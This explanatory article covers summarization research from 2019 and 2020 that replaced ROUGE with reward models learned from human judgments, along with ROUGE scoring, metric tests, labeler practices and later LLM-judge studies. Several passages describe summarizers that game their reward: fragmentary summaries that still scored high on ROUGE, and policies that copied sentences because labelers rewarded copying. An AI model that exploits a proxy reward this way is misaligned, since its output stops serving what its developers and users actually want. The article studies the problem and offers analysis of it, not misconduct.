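# Learned human-judgment rewards in place of ROUGE: summarization research of 2019 and 2020

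## Summaries, ROUGE and reinforcement learning before 2019

Automatic summarization uses a computer to shorten a text while keeping its main information. Since the mid-2010s, most research on it has used neural networks, which learn from large collections of documents paired with human-written summaries. To compare the quality of different systems' summaries inexpensively, most researchers settled on ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words and word sequences a generated summary shares with a human-written one. From 2015, some groups also used ROUGE in training, through reinforcement learning that rewarded a system for raising its score.

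Word overlap is a rough measure of a summary's quality. In 2019 and 2020, three projects instead trained a model to predict people's judgments of summaries and used the model's score as the reward. The papers are *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, by Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), and *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020). Their procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became the usual way to train language-model assistants such as ChatGPT.

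### Kinds of summary and the two datasets

*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of summarization method by where the summary's words come from. An extractive method assembles the summary from passages of the source, usually whole sentences. An abstractive method may use words and phrases that the source does not contain, as a person writing an abstract does. Extraction is easier because a copied sentence is already grammatical and will usually still be true. Only an abstractive system can paraphrase or generalize, but it can also make factual errors. In one of the paper's examples, the source article reports that Nigeria's president-elect promised to fight the causes of his country's instability, but a plain neural network wrote that his administration was confident it could "destabilize nigeria's economy".

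A summarization dataset pairs each document with a human-written summary, called the reference summary. Researchers train models to imitate the reference summaries and test them by comparing their output with reference summaries.

CNN/DM began as a reading test. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail. Both news sites add a few bullet points, or highlights, that sum up parts of each article. The researchers blanked out one name in a bullet and had a machine fill the gap using the article. One bullet, with the name restored, reads "Producer Oisin Tymon will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says." Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond*, turned this into a summarization dataset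 by restoring all of a story's bullets in their original order and treating each as a sentence. The version that See and colleagues used has 287,226 training pairs of articles and reference summaries. Its articles average 781 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and its summaries average 56 tokens, or between three and four sentences.

Hermann and colleagues point out that the bullets are abstractive and do not simply copy sentences, but they can still stay very close to the article. Apart from the producer's name and the tense of one verb, every word of the Clarkson bullet appears in the article's first sentence. News writers tend to put the main facts at the top, so a crude baseline called lead-3, which uses the article's first three sentences as the summary, does well on this dataset.

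The TL;DR dataset comes from Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums on different topics. People who write long posts there often add a line or two of summary labeled "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The full dataset has about three million posts with these summaries. Stiennon and colleagues cut it to 123,169, keeping only forums that a general reader can follow and summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so that length would affect the judgments as little as possible. In one of their examples, a 20-year-old man explains that he met a girl at a festival, that they are cycling to the beach the next day, and that he has never been on a real date, although he once had a girlfriend for three years. His summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified" and then asks what to bring and what to do. It leaves out the festival and the cycling, and someone who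 reads only the summary could easily misunderstand the part about the relationship.

A TL;DR reference is a summary that one person typed under a post, without an editor. Stiennon and colleagues still preferred the dataset to CNN/DM for training, because simple extraction already works very well on CNN/DM's news articles but poorly on Reddit posts.

### How ROUGE scores a summary

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004; the name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. Its most common versions differ in what they count:

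- ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the generated summary (the candidate) and the reference have in common.
- ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words that they have in common.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed, and counts its words.

If a word or pair repeats, its number of matches is the smaller of its counts in the two texts. Recall, R, is the total number of matches divided by the number of words (or pairs) in the reference, and precision, P, is the same total divided by the number in the candidate. Summarization papers mostly report the harmonic mean of the two, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which penalizes a candidate that gains matches merely by being long. The score lies between 0 and 1, though papers usually multiply it by 100.

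Take the reference "my boss fired my brother" and the candidate "my brother fired my boss". The candidate contains exactly the same five words, so ROUGE-1 is 5/5, or 1.0. The reference has four pairs of adjacent words: "my boss", "boss fired", "fired my" and "my brother". Three of them are in the candidate too, which lacks only "boss fired", so ROUGE-2 is 3/4, or 0.75. The longest series in the same order is "my … fired my", three words out of five, so ROUGE-L is 0.6. (Both sentences have the same length, which makes precision, recall and F1 equal throughout.) These are high scores for a sentence that gets the wrong person fired. A candidate that tells the story correctly in other words does much worse:

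| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| my brother fired my boss | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| my manager sacked my sibling | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The example is extreme, since few real summaries are perfect scrambles of their references. Averaging scores over thousands of documents also evens out many such errors. Böhm and colleagues accept that ROUGE ranks whole systems fairly reliably, but they object that it tracks people's judgments of single summaries poorly.

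ROUGE scores on CNN/DM were somewhat awkward even for ranking systems, because the lead-3 baseline of See and colleagues, which involves no learning, outscored their best model by 40.34 to 39.53 on ROUGE-1. That model had beaten earlier abstractive systems by at least two points.

### A summarizer as a policy

A neural summarizer writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the document and the summary so far, and then picks one. In ordinary supervised training, the correct token at each step comes from the reference summary, and the training algorithm raises that token's probability. A model trained only this way is a supervised baseline.

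*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) gives two reasons why this kind of imitation does not lead to the best ROUGE scores. The first, usually called exposure bias, is that the model always continues from a correct beginning during training but has to continue from its own words in use, so its mistakes accumulate. The second is that an article can be summarized well in many ways, and supervised training gives credit for only one. OpenAI's plain-language account of the 2020 project adds the more basic objection that a model that learns to imitate people will also imitate their bad writing.

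Reinforcement learning trains a model on ratings of its output instead of a word-by-word answer key. An agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that rates how well it did, and adjusts to get higher rewards. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. For a summarizer, an action is the choice of the next token, and the reward typically arrives once, when the summary is complete. Ziegler and colleagues explain that a language model can already serve as a policy because it gives a probability for every possible continuation of a text. If the text so far is the document, the continuation can be the summary.

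The algorithm of Paulus and colleagues shows how a single number can train such a model. For each article the model produces two summaries. It draws one at random according to its own probabilities, word by word, and writes the other by always taking the most probable word. Both get a score against the reference. The training loss is then

L = (r(ŷ) − r(yˢ)) × Σ log p(yˢₜ),

where yˢ is the random summary, ŷ the one made of most probable words, r the score, and the sum runs over the log-probabilities of the words in yˢ. Suppose the random summary scores 0.45 and the other 0.40. The bracket is −0.05, so the way to lower the loss is to make the words of the random summary more probable. Had it scored 0.35, the same step would have made them less probable. Over many articles the model drifts toward whatever scores well.

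ROUGE suited this scheme, though r could be another score. Supervised training works by calculating how a small change in each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would change the loss. This doesn't work with ROUGE, because a small change usually leaves the chosen words, and therefore the score, the same, and when a word does change, it changes abruptly. Reinforcement learning needs only the score. ROUGE was also free and instant to compute, the datasets already held hundreds of thousands of reference summaries to compare against, and researchers already judged one another's systems by it. According to Böhm and colleagues, by 2019 it was the most widely used reward in summarization systems of this type.

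Paulus and colleagues warned in 2017 that optimizing ROUGE alone can harm quality. On CNN/DM, their model with only ROUGE-L as its reward had the highest ROUGE-1 of their models, 41.16 against 38.30 for pure imitation. But human raters gave its summaries 4.18 out of 10 for readability, compared with 6.76 for the imitation model. Many of its summaries ended in broken-off sentences. One about the racing driver Jenson Button ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." and still scored higher on ROUGE-1 than the readable versions from the other models.

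To fix this, they trained the model on a weighted mixture of the two losses, using imitation to keep the prose readable and ROUGE-L to guide the content. This worked fairly well, as readability rose to 7.04 and ROUGE-1, at 39.87, stayed above the imitation model's score. But the training still targeted word overlap, so the model had no direct incentive to report correctly who fired whom.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

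People could supply the reward themselves, but a training run produces more text than anyone could pay them to read. Ziegler and colleagues' policies wrote two million summaries or other pieces of text in each run.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had already used human judgments to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, without showing them the game score or any other built-in reward. A person watched two clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and marked which was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. A neural network learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices. The agent trained with that score as its reward while the person compared new clips of its improved behavior and the network learned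 from those comparisons.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and each answer took them three to five seconds on average. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the standard tasks. With about an hour of feedback, the researchers could also teach behavior that nobody had a formula for, such as a backflip. The approach suited summarization too, because most readers can tell a good summary from a bad one but would struggle to write down a rule for the difference.

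Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training because this stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. A learned reward is still a proxy, and an agent can exploit it much as the 2017 summarizer exploited ROUGE.

### The three projects

Böhm and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University, published their work in September 2019. They came to learned rewards through summarization research, where others had already tried to learn better evaluation metrics from human scores. They used an existing dataset from 2018, in which crowd workers had rated 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/DM articles. Their reward model is a small network on top of BERT-Large, a pretrained text encoder with about 340 million parameters, which they left unchanged because they had so little data. They used the model's score as the reward to train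 an extractive summarizer and the sentence-selecting part of an abstractive one.

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI published in the same month and describe the two efforts as concurrent. Christiano is a co-author, and the paper applies the 2017 method to language. Its policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Labelers from Scale AI read a document with four possible summaries and picked the best. The largest summarization runs on TL;DR and CNN/DM each used 60,000 of these comparisons. The team also trained the model on two simpler tasks, continuing a passage of fiction in a cheerful style and in a vividly descriptive one.

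Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, published their paper in September 2020, and six of the nine authors had worked on the 2019 paper. They used larger models in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, this time between two summaries each. They were partly motivated by long-term concerns. They write that a summarizer that makes up a fact does little harm and is easy to catch, but that more powerful systems doing more important work will probably make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. They trained only on Reddit posts and held back the CNN/DM articles to test whether what the model had learned would carry over to news.

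## Checking whether a metric can serve as a reward

Before training a summarizer on a metric, researchers can ask people to rate several summaries of the same document and check whether the metric ranks them in the same order. This takes little effort compared with a reinforcement learning run, and it resembles training. The algorithm of Paulus and colleagues, for instance, learns from the difference between two summaries' scores, so if the metric ranks them in the wrong order, that step makes the model worse.

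### Ranking systems and ranking summaries

Researchers measure a metric's agreement with people at two levels. For a system-level correlation, they average each system's metric scores and its human ratings over many documents, then compare the averages across systems. For a summary-level correlation, they compare the scores and ratings of individual summaries. The usual statistics are Spearman's ρ, which compares how two sets of scores rank the same items, and Pearson's r, which measures how close their relationship is to a straight line. Both run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no correlation.

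A metric can rank systems well but individual summaries badly, because averaging over many documents removes much of the error. Suppose one system writes better summaries than another, but a metric scores the better system's summary higher on only 56% of documents. If the errors are independent, the metric will favor the better system on a majority of 1,000 documents more than 99.9% of the time, even though it is only slightly better than chance on any one document.

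Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, report that ROUGE-L ranked question-answering systems much as human raters did, but its correlation with the raters was only 0.31 among a single system's answers. They also describe a series of summarization competitions in which systems tuned for ROUGE eventually matched the ROUGE scores of human-written summaries, though the systems' human ratings had hardly improved.

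Böhm and colleagues argue that ROUGE is a badly misleading reward for reinforcement learning because it is unreliable on single summaries. Random errors would probably do less harm than this suggests, since training averages over many documents. Systematic errors are more dangerous because a policy can learn them. For example, if longer summaries tend to get higher scores whatever their quality, the policy will learn to write long summaries.

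Böhm and colleagues also distinguish a good reward from a good evaluation metric. An evaluation metric should rank summaries correctly at every level of quality and work for different kinds of summary and text. A reward can be specific to one task, but above all it has to separate the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones, because a policy moves toward whatever scores highest. A metric that reliably gives gibberish low scores but ranks decent summaries in random order may correlate fairly well with human ratings. It would still be a poor reward, because it would stop guiding the policy usefully once the policy stopped writing gibberish.

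### Five summaries of each of 500 articles

To test ROUGE in this way, Böhm and colleagues used the ratings that Chaganty and colleagues had collected for 500 randomly chosen CNN/DM articles. Each article had five summaries: the reference, two from models by See and colleagues, and two from models by Paulus and colleagues. Crowd workers rated each summary's fluency, redundancy and overall quality on a three-point scale from −1 to 1. Böhm and colleagues report five ratings per summary and treated the average overall quality rating as the correct score.

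The twelve metrics tested all compare a summary with the reference. They include ROUGE, as well as BLEU and METEOR, two overlap measures from translation research. Two others, InferSent-Cosine and BERT-Cosine, use a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers that partly reflects its meaning, then measure how similar the two lists are.

Correlation covers the whole range of quality, so the researchers added two measures that concern only the top. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked among the top two of its article's five. They then compared the summaries that a metric identified as good with those that people had rated as good:

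- G-Pre (precision) is the share of the metric's good summaries that are good according to people.
- G-Rec (recall) is the share of people's good summaries that the metric also identifies.

If a metric marks ten summaries as good and people agree about four of them, G-Pre is 0.40. If people consider nine summaries good in all, G-Rec is 4/9, or 0.44. Most of the real results were close to these numbers:

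| Metric | G-Pre | G-Rec | Spearman's ρ | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Cosine | 0.440 | 0.484 | 0.312 | 0.335 |
| InferSent-Cosine | 0.417 | 0.460 | 0.329 | 0.339 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.409 | 0.446 | 0.311 | 0.307 |
| METEOR | 0.409 | 0.444 | 0.305 | 0.285 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.408 | 0.444 | 0.259 | 0.278 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.392 | 0.428 | 0.290 | 0.304 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.390 | 0.426 | 0.274 | 0.297 |

When a metric's precision is below one half, most of the summaries it marks as good are not good. A system trained to maximize ROUGE-1 would be rewarded for the wrong summaries about six times in ten, and ROUGE-1 also misses more than half of the good ones. Picking at random might do nearly as well. Leaving ties aside, at most two of an article's five summaries can be good, so a random pick is right at most 40% of the time, and less often if few summaries reach a rating of 0.5.

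The summaries that people rated highest had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as those they rated lower, which makes ROUGE-2 a poor reward. BERT-Cosine did a little better than word overlap, but it depends on a single reference summary. The reward model that Böhm and colleagues trained on these ratings needs no reference, and its scores correlated with human ratings at a ρ of about 0.5.

Disagreement among the raters explains little of ROUGE-1's low correlation with human ratings (r = 0.304). Chaganty and colleagues found that ratings of the same summary varied about as much as true quality varied between summaries. Even a perfect metric would therefore reach an r of only about 0.91 against the average of five ratings, or 0.82 against the average of two. The 0.82 may be the fairer comparison, because they mention only two or three raters per item.

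A more serious limitation is that Chaganty and colleagues asked raters only about the quality of the language and left the choice of content for future work. The raters saw the summary without the article, so they could not tell if a fluent summary named the wrong person as having been fired. ROUGE, however, mainly measures content. The study therefore shows that ROUGE is bad at identifying well-written summaries, but it provides much less evidence about whether ROUGE can identify summaries that report the right things.

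### Pairs of summaries from the same model

Stiennon and colleagues ran a test that largely avoids this problem, because their labelers judged how well a summary conveyed the original text. The labelers compared two summaries of the same document, and the researchers counted how often a metric gave the higher score to the one the labeler had chosen. Random guessing would match the labeler 50% of the time. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model with the same sampling randomness, so a metric couldn't do well just by giving higher scores to a better model's output.

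The researchers did this for four sets of summaries, one per column below. The first two are TL;DR summaries by supervised baselines, the third is TL;DR summaries by the policy they had trained on human feedback, and the fourth is news summaries by a model trained on CNN/DM references. Each figure is the percentage of pairs on which a method agreed with a labeler.

| Method | TL;DR, 1.3B supervised | TL;DR, 6.7B supervised | TL;DR, 6.7B human feedback | CNN/DM, 6.7B supervised |
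|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 68.6 | 70.8 | 60.4 | 66.9 |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 66.5 |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8 | 67.5 | 57.4 | 64.8 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 | 56.9 | 49.9 | 55.2 |
| Length | 54.4 | 56.9 | 55.8 | 62.4 |
| Copying | 58.0 | 56.4 | 52.7 | 49.6 |
| Probability under the 6.7B supervised baseline | 61.9 | 54.3 | 47.3 | 47.6 |

On the supervised TL;DR summaries, ROUGE was right about 57% of the time, which is better than chance but no better than always choosing the summary that copied more from the post. Always choosing the longer summary did as well as ROUGE in one of the two sets, and beat it by seven points on the news articles. ROUGE also scored the longer summary higher in 59 or 60% of the supervised pairs, so some of its small advantage over chance may come from length alone.

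The larger reward model did about as well as a second labeler in every column, including the news summaries, although its training comparisons all came from Reddit. It had an advantage over ROUGE on TL;DR because it had learned from many thousands of the same labelers' judgments. The combined vote of at least three labelers did better still, predicting another labeler's choice 74.4% of the time on the first set.

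Every method did worse on summaries from the human-feedback policy than on those from the 6.7B supervised baseline, though the score for length fell by only about one point. ROUGE fell to 49.9%, no better than chance, and the larger reward model fell from about 70% to 62.3%. The reward model was at a disadvantage because the policy had been trained to maximize its score and may already have made most of the improvements the reward model could detect.

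The comparisons themselves had also become harder, since agreement between labelers fell from 70.8% to 60.4%, which halved its margin over chance from about 21 points to about 10. ROUGE started only 7 points above chance, so losing half its margin would have left it at about 53.5%. The measured 49.9% has a standard error of 2.1 points, so it is not far enough below 53.5% to show that ROUGE deteriorated faster than human agreement. But because ROUGE started with a much smaller margin, any signal it still had was too weak to be of much use for improving this policy further.

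### Why the signal fades as summaries improve

Some of the decline would happen to almost any metric. Suppose a metric's score is the summary's true quality plus an unrelated error. If σ_q is the spread (standard deviation) of quality and σ_e the spread of the errors, the correlation between score and quality is

r = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²).

When the metric's errors have three times the spread of summary quality, r is 0.32, close to ROUGE's figure in the study by Böhm and colleagues. If training removes the worst summaries and halves the spread of quality while the errors stay the same, r drops to 0.16 because the differences in quality are smaller relative to the errors. The same effect applies to human judgments, which fits the drop in agreement among labelers.

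Metrics that rely on a reference can also give low scores to good answers that use different words. In the question-answering data of Chaganty and colleagues, 56% of the distinct answers were correct but had a ROUGE-L score below 0.5, while only 1.3% were wrong and scored above it. For example, one system correctly defined onomatopoeia as naming a thing or action by a vocal imitation of its sound, but scored 0.23 because the reference used other words. A high score was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a low score could mean either a wrong answer or a right one in unexpected words. Once a system is mostly right, differences in ROUGE mainly reflect its choice of words.

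The metric also gives its highest score to a summary that matches the reference exactly, so a policy that learns to write something better can score lower. This is a practical concern on both datasets, where the references are hurried lines under Reddit posts or bullet points that accompany news stories.

### Later tests of ROUGE and of language models as judges

Newer studies have mostly confirmed the case against ROUGE. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined how much its scores depend on which human-written summary serves as the reference. They used SummEval, a set of 100 CNN/DM articles with eleven human-written summaries each, and scored every human summary against the other ten. The highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores for the same article were about 35 points apart on average, while the scores of all the summarization systems they tested typically spanned less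 than 20 points. Most datasets have only one reference per article, so choosing a different one could easily change which system scored highest.

Casola and colleagues also collected new ratings of summaries by four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, for 48 documents in 12 genres. ROUGE and similar metrics had little or no correlation with the ratings of single summaries. The correlations were weaker than on SummEval, whose summaries came from systems from 2017 to 2019. This is consistent with metrics becoming less informative as summaries improve, but the genres also differ, so quality may not be the only cause. The raters usually scored the language models' summaries slightly above the human ones, so similarity to a human reference is a doubtful goal. Even so, ROUGE appeared in 79% of the recent summarization papers that Casola and colleagues surveyed.

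A common alternative is to ask a language model to rate the summary directly, usually without a reference. *The illusion of a perfect metric*, a 2025 review of such methods, cites a comparison in which language-model judges correlated with human judgments better than older metrics did, but the correlations were still low to moderate and varied widely.

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, tested language-model judges and older metrics on seven datasets, including the TL;DR ratings of Stiennon and colleagues. They report Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated. On SummEval, three language models voting together scored 0.84 for accuracy, while ROUGE-L scored 0.55. On TL;DR, the best single judge scored 0.35, above ROUGE-L at 0.24 but below the best older metric at 0.38.

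Averaging probably explains much of the gap between the datasets. On SummEval, a τ of 0.38 is barely statistically significant, as expected when comparing about 16 systems. On TL;DR, a τ of 0.05 is highly significant, which would take around 2,000 summaries. The high SummEval figures therefore seem to be system-level correlations, while the TL;DR figures are for single summaries, the level that matters for a reward.

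Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied SummEval one summary at a time. They had 17 language models rate 1,600 summaries, then used a statistical model to estimate each summary's quality separately from the models' ratings and from human ratings. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.37. The language models and people were also inconsistent on different criteria. The models had particular trouble judging whether a summary's facts matched the article, and less trouble than people judging whether it was well organized. A policy trained on such a judge's ratings might easily learn to get high ratings for summaries with factual errors.

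These judges were small, with at most 14 billion parameters (32 billion in the study by Nguyen and colleagues). Stronger models may do better, but the choice of human raters mattered more than judge size. When Cong and colleagues dropped the judges with fewer than 7 billion parameters, the correlation rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. It rose to 0.69 when they also dropped the five crowd workers' ratings, leaving those of the three experts.

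## Collecting human judgments of summaries

A reward model learns what people consider a good summary only from its labels, so if many labelers share a habit, such as favoring copied sentences, the model learns it too. This happened to Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, and their policies mostly copied sentences from the source text. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues changed nearly everything about how they hired, instructed and checked their labelers.

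### Ratings or comparisons

Like Böhm and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues began with ratings, using a scale from 1 to 10. At best, ratings give researchers more information than choices do, because they show how far apart two summaries are. But good labelers often used the scale differently, so the researchers had to convert the scores to a common scale, a noisy process. Scores also drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing policy's summaries and adjusted what they considered a 7. Careless work was hard to detect, because if most honest scores are 7s and 8s, someone who enters those scores without reading the summaries can look competent.

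Comparisons avoid much of this. A generous labeler is generous to every summary of a document, so the generosity doesn't affect which one wins. In the team's experiments on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores. The main drawback is that a comparison doesn't show whether both summaries were good or both were terrible. Stiennon and colleagues also trained on comparisons, but kept a seven-point scale for some of their evaluations, such as when two models' news summaries differed too much in length to compare directly.

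### How many summaries and how many labels

A labeler has to read the document before judging any summary of it, and the document is much longer than the summaries. To get more information from each reading, Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four summaries at a time and asked for the best. Each answer ranks one summary above three others, rather than above just one as in a pairwise comparison.

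Choosing among four summaries is hard because often all of them are flawed, and the labeler must weigh a grammatical error in one against a missing point in another. Honest labelers settle such cases differently, and the researchers found it hard to be consistent themselves. They suggest asking people to describe or correct a summary's problems instead. Two labelers who disagree about which problem is worst may still accept that the other has found a real one, which makes their work easier to check. Neither OpenAI project trained its reward model on such descriptions or corrections.

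Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers two summaries at a time and usually collected one label per pair, though combining several labels would have been more reliable. Where they had enough repeated judgments to check, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer among three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If the three labelers' disagreements with the researchers had been independent, the majority would have agreed 81% of the time. The shortfall suggests that labelers tended to make mistakes on the same pairs, or that the researcher sometimes chose differently from most labelers. Three labels on one pair also cost about as much as one label on each of three pairs, and the team preferred to cover more pairs.

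### Collecting before, during or between training runs

In offline collection, labelers judge only the starting model's summaries, before reinforcement learning begins. This is simple, but as training changes the policy, the reward model scores summaries that are less and less like the ones people judged. In online collection, labelers judge the current policy's summaries throughout training, as labelers did with the behavior of simulated robots in earlier work by Christiano and colleagues.

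Ziegler and colleagues used online collection for their main summarization runs, with a schedule for how many labels they wanted before the policy wrote its nth summary:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²).

Here N₀ and N are the numbers of labels at the start and end, and two million is the number of summaries in a run. The schedule requires most labels early. For example, a run that started with 10,000 labels and ended with 60,000 would need 47,500 by the halfway point. If the labelers fell behind, the system paused training until they caught up. It also retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, each time from the starting language model and on all the labels collected so far.

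Collecting judgments during training required fast answers. OpenAI's post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that a judgment typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy had written the summaries. Scale AI, the labeling company, writes in *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) that it had to maintain quality at scale without having labelers check one another's work. By the time it identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers might already have gone into the reward model. OpenAI's researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had ended. A bug in any part of the system could also break the entire run, and the researchers often had to switch back to offline collection for a while to find it.

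Ziegler and colleagues concluded that summarization needed online collection, but their evidence is fairly weak. In their table of human evaluations, labelers preferred the online policy to an offline policy with the same number of labels on 64% of TL;DR posts and 65% of news articles. The paper's introduction gives the TL;DR figure as 71% and does not explain the difference. They also warn that results vary considerably between training runs, and that repeating runs with human labelers was expensive. This variation may be large, since the same table shows a policy trained on 30,000 labels beating the policy trained on 60,000 on 60% of TL;DR posts. That margin is nearly as wide as the one for online collection, even though more labels should have helped. On the fiction-writing tasks, online and offline collection worked about equally well.

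For future work they recommended batched collection, a compromise between the two. Researchers collect a large batch of labels on the starting model's summaries, train a reward model, and then train the policy while the reward model stays fixed. They then collect another batch on the new policy's summaries and repeat the cycle. Labelers can take days over a batch, which leaves time to check their work, and engineers can test each stage separately. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this method, which they called "offline", but did not test it against online collection.

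### The copying policies of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues' main policies started from the pretrained GPT-2 model and were trained without reference summaries. To evaluate them, the researchers had three labelers compare the policy's summary with a competing one for each of 1,024 test documents per dataset. The table gives the share of documents for which a majority chose the policy's summary.

| Competing summary | TL;DR | CNN/DM |
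|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised baseline, then human feedback | 80% | 74% |
| Reference summary | 96% | 84% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |

Majority votes make such margins look wider. If each labeler independently favored the policy 88% of the time, the majority would favor it on 96% of posts. Even 88% would be remarkable against human-written summaries if it fairly measured quality, but the policy lost to lead-3, which also beat the reference summaries, on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles.

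The policy's copying helps explain both results. It copied 71% of its summary sentences whole from the post on TL;DR and 98% from the article on CNN/DM, although the model had no built-in copying mechanism. For example, its summary of a story about a solar-powered airplane consists of two sentences from the article, one about bad weather grounding the plane in China and one about a planned overnight stop that had lasted two and a half weeks.

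The researchers also read summaries of 30 documents from each dataset and counted how many contained only statements the source supported. The table combines these counts with OpenAI's figures on copying.

| Summaries by | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Sentences copied, CNN/DM | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised baseline | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
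| Supervised baseline, then human feedback | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| People (references) | 1% | 3% | not counted | not counted |

Thirty documents are enough to show that the copying policy was more accurate than the supervised baseline, but not enough to show that human feedback made the supervised baseline more accurate. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into false statements.

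The policy was selective about what it copied. On CNN/DM, 78% of its summaries began with the article's first three words, but this fell to 1.4% for articles that opened with a label such as "Winner:". On TL;DR, it almost never copied an opening "hi" or "okay". The researchers therefore call their policies "smart copiers", but they add that the starting model also skipped such openings, so the reward model may have learned nothing more subtle than to reward copying.

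The models' ROUGE ranking differed from the labelers'. Averaged over ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, the copying policy scored 11.2 on TL;DR and 28.7 on CNN/DM, below the supervised baseline's 11.9 and 31.1. The supervised baseline further trained on human feedback scored highest of the trained models, with 12.5 and 31.6. The labelers still preferred the copying policy to this model, which was reasonable given the accuracy counts.

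### Two explanations for the copying

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. In their written instructions, the researchers told labelers that a good summary "accurately states the important points", makes sense on its own and adds nothing from outside the text, but they did not tell them to mark a summary down for copying. The starting model occasionally copied sentences. On this account, the labelers were following their instructions when they chose the copied sentences, which were true, and training then made copying more frequent.

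It doesn't explain why labelers preferred copies to the reference summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their second explanation is that labelers wanted to work quickly. Checking a paraphrase for accuracy requires reading the document carefully, but labelers can spot a copied sentence at a glance. OpenAI describes the resulting rule of thumb as "if the summary copies, then select it."

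On news articles, later evidence partly supports the labelers. Stiennon and colleagues found that their own, much more closely supervised labelers also preferred lead-3 to the CNN/DM references, giving it an average of 6.23 out of 7 against 5.54. Suspecting a mistake, they examined a sample of 143 cases and read the labelers' explanations for the 20 in which lead-3 scored at least three points higher. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because the news site had written them for people who had already seen the headline, and ten contained information that was not in the article. Lead-3 summaries were also about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher after adjusting for length, at 5.68.

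The Reddit results are harder to defend. The 2019 labelers preferred lead-3, the first three sentences of a post, to the author's own summary on 97% of posts, while the 2020 labelers gave simple copying from posts poor marks. It is hard to believe that the opening of a rambling Reddit post summarizes it better than its author did nearly every time. Some of the difference between the two years may come from the reference summaries, because the 2020 team removed very short ones, which were usually bad.

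### How the problem escaped notice

Scale AI checked its labelers by first teaching the task to a small trusted group, who judged many summaries by the starting model. It kept the items on which several of them agreed, mixed these in with the real work, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. This probably worked well at the beginning of a run, but as the policy changed, its summaries stopped looking like the test items, and a freelancer's score on those items became less relevant to the rest of their work. A freelancer who simply picked summaries with copied sentences may also have passed, because the starting model was accurate when it copied and the trusted labelers would often have picked the same summaries.

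The final evaluation could not reveal the copying either, because Scale's labelers both supplied the training labels and judged the finished policies. If labelers reward copying, the policy learns to copy, and the same labelers then rate it highly. Ziegler and colleagues call this way of evaluating a model "perilous". A good result shows that the policy learned what labelers choose, which may differ from what the researchers wanted. The researchers were suspicious of a 96% win over human-written summaries. They also labeled results themselves throughout the project, but they felt uneasy about publishing judgments of their own models and reported only their accuracy counts.

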